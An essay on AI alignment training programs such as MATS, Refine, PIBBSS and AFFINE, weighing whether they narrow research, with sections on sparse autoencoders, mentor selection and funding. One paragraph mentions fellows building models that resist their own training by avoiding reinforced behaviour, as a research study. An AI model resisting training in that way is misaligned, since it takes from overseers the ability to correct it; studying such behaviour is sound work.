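Sparse autoencoders were among the most popular interpretability tools from 2023, but many researchers later lost confidence in them. They are a useful test case for whether these programs narrow research, because critics can point to a rush into one method and defenders can point to how quickly the field corrected itself.

As a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, x, that may be thousands of entries long. Individual entries often seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that translates x into a much longer list, f, in which almost every entry is zero, and then uses f to build a copy of x, written x̂. Researchers train it to make this sum as small as possible:

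‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first part is large when the copy is poor. The second is large when many entries of f are active, and the researcher chooses its weight, λ. Researchers hope that each entry of f will then stand for one concept, such as a city or a flattering tone. The method probably appealed to newcomers because they could apply it to a small model, look through the concepts it found and have results within weeks.

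MATS took part in the surge. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that includes this work, featured in 37 per cent of talks in winter 2023–24. If the same share of the 63 fellows worked on it, about 23 did, though it is not known how many of them used sparse autoencoders. Joseph Bloom, one of Nanda's fellows that winter, also wrote a software library for sparse autoencoders, which may have spread the method further than his own research did.

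However, companies had far more computing power and engineers than the programs did. Anthropic's interpretability team said that its 2024 work applying sparse autoencoders to a large model would have been impossible without research engineers solving very hard engineering problems. A fellow with a few months and a modest budget could not have done that work. Most likely the companies' results made the method exciting, and the programs supplied people and tools to follow it up. The programs' share of the surge is unknown, but it could be estimated by checking how many people who published sparse autoencoder papers had first been fellows, and whether they took up the method before or after joining a program.

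According to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results in 2025 from using sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, and deprioritised the research. By that August, only one of MATS's 71 posters mentioned sparse autoencoders. It came from the stream of Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, and reported that they were promising for a different use, analysing large collections of text.

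The fellows were therefore not tied to sparse autoencoders, the method they had trained on, and the field changed course within about two years. Critics had also raised objections while the method was still popular, so its limits were not overlooked. But the reassessment came from a company team with close links to the mentors. If fellows gave up the method because their mentors did, their agreement adds little to the evidence against it, since they might have followed their mentors just as readily if the mentors had been wrong.

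Much of the effort then moved to "pragmatic interpretability", which the *Shallow Review* describes as using lightweight tools on specific safety problems instead of trying to understand everything a network does. In his 2026 stream, Nanda starts by asking what stands in the way of a good outcome from advanced AI, then selects the problems that researchers can usefully study on today's models. Critics will say this favors problems because they are easy to study, but Nanda applies that filter only after considering which problems are likely to matter.

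### Other explanations

Alignment might have moved towards experiments even if nobody had started a training program. In MATS's 2024 interviews, safety teams at the large AI companies had a backlog of experiments and wanted, above all, people who could design and run them quickly. Small organisations usually existed to pursue one founder's idea, so few of them wanted another person with their own ideas. One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many original thinkers they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The interviews are good evidence of what employers wanted, but not of what the field needed.

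These employers influence programs as well as graduates. One critic of MATS argues that the organisations hiring machine-learning researchers have the most money and attract the most applicants, so any program that serves as a hiring route will face pressure to produce machine-learning researchers. Kidd largely agrees with this description but sees it as a strength. He also expects demand to shift back towards people with a broad view of alignment as AI systems take over more of the experimental work.

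Funders have also discouraged variety. Kidd argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that grantmakers have concentrated on individual researchers and sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of new organisations. Someone with an unusual agenda might then get a grant for a year but be unable to hire a team. Kidd has an interest in this argument because he runs a program whose alumni start organisations, but it plausibly explains why new agendas might stay small however many people the programs train.

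Better models have also made more experiments possible. When MATS began in 2021 as a program for theorists, researchers could mostly only speculate about whether an AI system would resist its own training. In summer 2025, fellows built models that might resist training by avoiding the behaviour it was meant to reinforce, and studied how this happened. So some of the shift from theory to experiment comes from people still studying the same problem, but with better tools.

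The belief that little time remains has a similar effect. In his 2024 talk, Kidd cited a forecast of human-level AI in 2031 and suggested that if progress stalled for more than ten years, researchers should concentrate on AI with strong proofs of safety. MATS had written in 2023 that slower, more careful research would be wise if there were more time. People who expect to have only a few years will reasonably prefer projects that could help in that time, even if they consider the theoretical problems more fundamental.

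Theory also lost support because of its best-known advocates. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* points out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which pioneered agent foundations, later more or less declared defeat. Many people concluded that the whole approach was hopeless, and a newcomer could have reached that conclusion without joining a program.

All these causes affect the people who apply to be mentors before MATS chooses among them. Comparing the applicants with the cohort that resulted is therefore one way to see what MATS itself adds. For winter 2024–25, MATS published both:

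| Area | Mentors who applied | Fellows' places |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 28% | 23% |
| Oversight and control | 21% | 31% |
| Evaluations | 16% | 22% |
| Agency | 17% | 13% |
| Governance | 17% | 10% |

MATS reduced the most crowded area, as it had promised. But the places went to oversight, control and evaluations, which are mostly experimental, and agency and governance also shrank. The fellows ended up spread slightly less evenly than the applicants, even though MATS tried to include lower-rated mentors for variety. Without that effort, the spread might have been more uneven still. The comparison covers one cohort of 77 fellows, and MATS may have had good reasons to prefer the mentors it chose. It also misses any influence MATS has on who applies, for instance if researchers with unusual agendas assume they would be turned down. On these figures, MATS's choices added modestly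 to a shift towards experiments that had already begun for other reasons.

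## Programs built to bring new approaches into alignment

MATS keeps its research varied mainly by choosing among mentors who already have agendas. Three smaller programs set out to find approaches that no existing mentor offered.

| | Refine | PIBBSS fellowship | AFFINE seminar |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | August–October 2022 | Since 2022 | April–May 2026 |
| Length | 3 months | About 3 months | 1 month |
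| Participants | 5 | About 20 per cohort | 30 |
| Main teaching | One generalist mentor | Mentors from alignment | Participants teaching one another |
| Aim | Researchers with radically new agendas | Knowledge and people from other fields | People who understand the hardest problems |

### Refine

Adam Shimi ran the Refine program at Conjecture, a London AI company. In *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (Conjecture, 2022), he argued that no existing approach looked like a full solution, so the field needed many more people trying different approaches. He was writing about conceptual research, which is work on what the alignment problem is and what would count as solving it.

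Almost every route into conceptual research depended on mentors. Shimi thought that newcomers who learned about the problem from a mentor also absorbed the mentor's assumptions, which made it hard to see the problem differently. He called MATS an "accelerated PhD" in established agendas. Many people also believed, wrongly in his view, that they first had to read the whole literature, master maths and philosophy, or train in machine learning. People who started alone anyway got almost no feedback.

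One critic argued that, with few researchers and little time, the field should develop only about five to seven approaches. Kitcher's chemists faced the same trade-off, but they knew roughly how promising each method was.

Shimi advised all of Refine's participants himself instead of using specialist mentors, hoping that a generalist would pass on fewer assumptions. He selected applicants first for resourcefulness, then for unusual ideas, and only then for their understanding of alignment. Participants spent the first two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how alignment researchers reason. For the next ten weeks, each participant repeatedly proposed an idea, discussed its assumptions and weaknesses with Shimi, and then either wrote it up and dropped it or pursued the questions it had raised.

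A few weeks after the program ended, Shimi judged that none of the five participants had met its target. According to Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), two had their own research projects, but these did not differ radically from established approaches. One was still developing a project, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training. Together they had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. All five said Refine had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

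Shimi blamed recruitment first. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, where alignment was already a popular subject, so he was unlikely to attract linguists or sociologists. The teaching may also have worked against the program's aim, because a generalist mentor can pass on assumptions too. Apart from feedback on participants' ideas, the sessions mostly covered two concepts that Shimi was developing himself.

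He did not plan a second cohort, because running Refine properly would have taken more effort, and he thought MATS was doing a good job of training conceptual researchers and might adopt some of his ideas. He had also come to doubt the goal of training people to find new agendas, because it leaves the hard questions to the next generation, and he preferred to work on them directly.

One observer thought Shimi's verdict was too harsh, because even a perfectly run program would probably produce very few genuinely new directions. The cohort's small size supports this. If each participant had a one in ten chance of starting a radically new agenda, a group of five would produce none 59 per cent of the time. But the observer agreed that three months was clearly too short.

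The verdict on Refine also came early. One of its five participants, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, is now a director at Timaeus, an alignment research organisation. PIBBSS credits Gietelink Oldenziel with bringing the academic Dan Murfet into the field and so starting developmental interpretability. It is hard to say how much credit Refine deserves for this, because MATS lists the same agenda among those its own fellows helped to start, and two of Refine's participants were already deeply involved in alignment when they arrived.

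### PIBBSS

The PIBBSS fellowship pairs researchers who study subjects such as brains, evolution or political institutions with mentors in alignment. It is run by Principles of Intelligence and keeps the organisation's old name, which stood for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. According to PIBBSS (2026), the fellowship ran in London in summer 2026, and its first winter cohort, of about 20, is in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. The organisation also offers two-year research posts in Toronto on the mathematical foundations of AI. A pilot it ran with Iliad, which supports mathematical work on alignment, has become a taught course and a separate three-month fellowship, according to Principles of Intelligence's *Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship*.

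The first PIBBSS fellowship, in 2022, attracted 121 applicants for 20 places. The fellows included about five philosophers, four physicists or complex-systems researchers, four neuroscientists or cognitive scientists, three biologists and two economists. Sixteen of the 20 had little or no experience of technical discussions about AI risk. This showed that PIBBSS could recruit outsiders, at least from philosophy and the natural sciences, but it was much less successful at recruiting from legal theory, political theory and sociology.

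Getting outsiders to contribute was harder. PIBBSS judged that at least six to ten of the 20 made interesting progress. About half of the projects on agency, complex systems and the nature of minds went well, since their questions were close to ones the fellows already studied. Projects that applied outside knowledge to current AI systems had more trouble. A biologist may know how natural selection shapes behaviour, for example, but someone has to work out which parts of the comparison with training a neural network hold. Most of the fellows who managed this already knew some machine learning. This pattern is plausible but not firmly established, because there were only about five projects of this kind and the organisers were judging their own program.

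The 2022 fellows also published little by the end of the summer, partly because those with academic careers preferred to write papers, which take longer than forum posts. For 2023 the organisers required three written reports, added a public symposium and brought the fellows together in Prague for six weeks. They also chose fellows with about three more years of research experience on average. Nora and Dusan (2024), who ran the 2023 fellowship, were considerably more excited about its research than about the previous year's. Because the organisers made all these changes at once, we can't tell which of them helped.

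Several lines of work continued afterwards:

- Gabriel Weil, a law professor and 2023 fellow, proposed liability rules that would make AI developers pay for the risks they create, including punitive damages to cover risks too large to insure. He published the work and later joined PIBBSS's board.
- Ninell Oldenburg's 2023 project became a conference paper. It modelled how artificial agents could learn a community's rules by watching who follows them and who breaks them.
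- Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, applied computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that came from physics. A system that predicts a sequence well has to keep track of what state the source of the sequence might be in. Shai and colleagues found that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, represent these estimates in a geometric pattern. Shai founded an organisation, Simplex, to continue the work.

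Shai's agenda is probably PIBBSS's best-known success. But it came through a longer program for research affiliates rather than the fellowship, and the ideas were already fairly mature. Shai then arranged to supervise fellows at MATS. So an agenda from outside the field can start in a small program and reach many more newcomers through a large one.

More than 73 people have completed the PIBBSS fellowship, and some now work at Anthropic, Google, the UK's AI Security Institute and universities. PIBBSS does not report how many went to each or compare fellows with similar people who did not attend. Its figures also can't simply be added to those of other programs, because two programs may count the same person as a success. Clay studied more than 600 current and former fellows of nine programs, including MATS and PIBBSS, and found that over 10 per cent went on to another fellowship.

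A program for unusual ideas may also drift towards the mainstream. Ryan Kidd of MATS gave PIBBSS $25,000, but in *Why I funded PIBBSS* he worried that it was moving towards popular kinds of interpretability, which might be easier to fund. One of its founders replied that theoretical projects had often seemed promising but led to nothing tangible, because the researchers had no experiments with which to check their progress. The founder wanted roughly 10 to 15 per cent of each cohort to do machine-learning experiments, and would start to worry if the share rose above 20 per cent.

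### AFFINE

AFFINE held its first seminar in a chateau in the Czech countryside. One of its organisers, Mateusz Bagiński, had been a PIBBSS fellow in 2024. AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) put the cost at about $180,000, or roughly $6,000 for each of the 30 people who came. A private donor paid. The organisers thought it very likely that nobody would produce promising research. They hoped instead that people would leave with a deep enough understanding of the problem to work on it, explain it to governments or start organisations.

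Participants learned mainly from one another. They used an app that listed topics, and anyone who understood a topic could offer to explain it. The organisers said they chose this format because good mentors are scarce and because people rethink an idea when they have to teach it. But they thanked 19 mentors by name, some of whom came only for part of the month. The seminar is therefore weak evidence that participants can do without mentors.

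The organisers had promised not to judge anyone on output, but participants did not believe them and tried to work out what they secretly wanted. One participant recalls that halfway through the month the organisers held a compulsory meeting and told everyone to stop concentrating on results that were easy to show. The organisers eventually found it simplest to say that they were aiming for ambitious theory and "not for anything empirical". This may have freed participants from the pressure to publish, but the organisers were also telling them which kind of research to do. AFFINE could still add variety to the field, as van Niel's course did in microbiology, by teaching what larger programs neglect.

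AFFINE published its retrospective a month after the seminar. Participants rated their likelihood of recommending it at 9.1 out of 10, and its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6. On average, they were still in touch with 7.3 people they had met there. The ratings show that participants enjoyed and valued the month. They also rated its long-term effect on their productivity at 8 out of 10, but it was too soon for anyone to know this. The organisers admit that they cannot measure how freely people learned to think, and instead cite how often participants filled the whiteboards.

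A better test would follow participants for several years and ask researchers to judge the originality of their work without knowing where the participants had trained. AFFINE may have a rough comparison group in its online participants. So many people applied that Bagiński and Roberts, in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*, invited others to take part remotely. The comparison would be unfair if the strongest applicants got the places at the chateau, but it would still be more informative than a satisfaction survey.

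### Why variety is hard to recruit for

People who would bring a different approach may never hear about these programs, or may assume they are not eligible. One writer who had spent several years around student groups thought that students without a maths or machine-learning background often came away thinking they should avoid technical alignment. Career guides added to this by describing existing agendas without mentioning that someone could start a new one. This is only one person's impression, but it fits Refine's experience of advertising to people who already knew the field.

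Those who do arrive may still prefer work with clear steps. In a comment on AFFINE's proposal, Johannes Mayer, who later mentored there, wrote that the people he had tried to teach rarely made a serious attempt at the hard problems. Instead, they switched to an easier problem or studied linear algebra, which is difficult but has a clear next step. AFFINE's participants also looked for something to produce, even though they had free meals and no deadline. People who need a salary are under more pressure to produce something. Kidd reports that employers have little demand for people who connect new theory with experiments, though he thinks such people sometimes start whole areas of research.

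Newcomers also have to learn the field's vocabulary before anyone can understand their ideas, and may pick up its assumptions in the process. But an outsider may drop an old method because it doesn't help with the new problem, rather than because of pressure. One 2023 PIBBSS fellow concluded that some methods from computational neuroscience might not translate into anything useful for interpretability. In response to the difficulties of 2022, the organisers had already planned to favour people with machine-learning experience for projects on current AI systems. This probably makes those projects more likely to succeed, but it also brings in people who are already closer to the field.

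Original work may take longer than a program lasts. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people probably need several years to learn how to approach the central problems. Kidd suggests 12 to 24 months for people who connect theory and experiments. Both estimates come from experience, and no program has tested them by giving similar people different amounts of time.

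### Choices open to organisers

The randomised trial of the two-day economics workshop showed that a short program can change someone's career. There is much less evidence about how long people need to start a research agenda. Refine's participants had not started one after three months, while Shai had the support of a longer program. But Shai also had a doctorate and more than ten years of research experience. One reasonable design is a short program for many people, followed by a year or more of funding for a few. AFFINE originally planned to support about ten participants for another 11 months, but a longer fellowship was still only a plan when it published its retrospective.

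In Collins's study of lasers, laboratories learned to build the laser only from people who had already built one. If original research depends on similar skills, beginners who rely on peers instead of mentors can explain known ideas to one another but may not be able to teach one another how to find new ones. PIBBSS let a handful of its 2023 fellows work without a mentor, and the organisers thought this went well. But they allowed it only for people who had already shown they could work independently, so it might not suit most newcomers.

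It matters who selects participants, because good judges disagree. Neel Nanda and MATS's central reviewers, for example, disagreed about the people he was training. Richard Ngo, another mentor at AFFINE, objected to the program's preference for team players who care about saving the world, because it might exclude some of the most interesting scientists. An organiser replied that the aim was to keep out people who make good conversation impossible, and that eccentric geniuses were welcome.

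Programs usually average reviewers' scores, which also favours applicants nobody objects to. If three reviewers give one applicant 10, 4 and 4, the average is 6, and the applicant loses to someone who got three 7s. A program that wants variety could reserve a few places for applicants whom one reviewer strongly supports. This suggestion is untested, as far as the evidence here shows.

Whether outsiders should keep their own methods seems to depend on the question they study. Weil could use ordinary legal reasoning because liability is a legal question. PIBBSS's 2022 fellows found the transition harder when they studied how AI systems learn. The organisation later paired experts from theoretical fields with experienced machine-learning engineers, and says this greatly improved Shai's experiments. Working with an engineer may be better than retraining, because the newcomer can keep thinking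 like a physicist or a biologist. The evidence is one success that PIBBSS reported itself, but other programs could easily try the same pairing.

New approaches also need money after the program ends. The Canadian network on neural computation supported Hinton and his colleagues for eight years before most researchers changed their minds about neural networks, although they might have continued without it. Gavin Leech, who has volunteered on PIBBSS's admissions team, wrote that the program usually has less than a year's money in hand, even though its strategy depends on rare successes that may take a long time. Longer grants would probably help people stay with unpopular ideas, but they would also fund bad ideas for longer. A funder could limit this problem by agreeing at the start what the researchers should have learned after two years, without requiring them to have published anything.

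Finally, funders can support one large program or several rivals. Danchev and colleagues found that claims about drugs held up better when more independent groups supported them, which is a reason to prefer rivals if they are independent. Refine, PIBBSS and AFFINE are not very independent. Lucas Teixeira helped run Refine and later directed research at PIBBSS. Linda Linsefors took part in Refine, Vanessa Kosoy agreed to evaluate its research, and both mentored at AFFINE. The overlap helps organisers learn from earlier mistakes, but it also gives a small circle of people a lot of influence over which ideas count as new and promising.

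A large program with separate streams could offer as much variety as several small ones that share the same people, if each stream can choose its own fellows. Even so, Kidd thinks the field needs a separate home for "weird ideas". To get the independence that Lwoff's laboratory had from the phage group, funders would probably have to support people who already have their own colleagues, methods and reasons for studying the problem.
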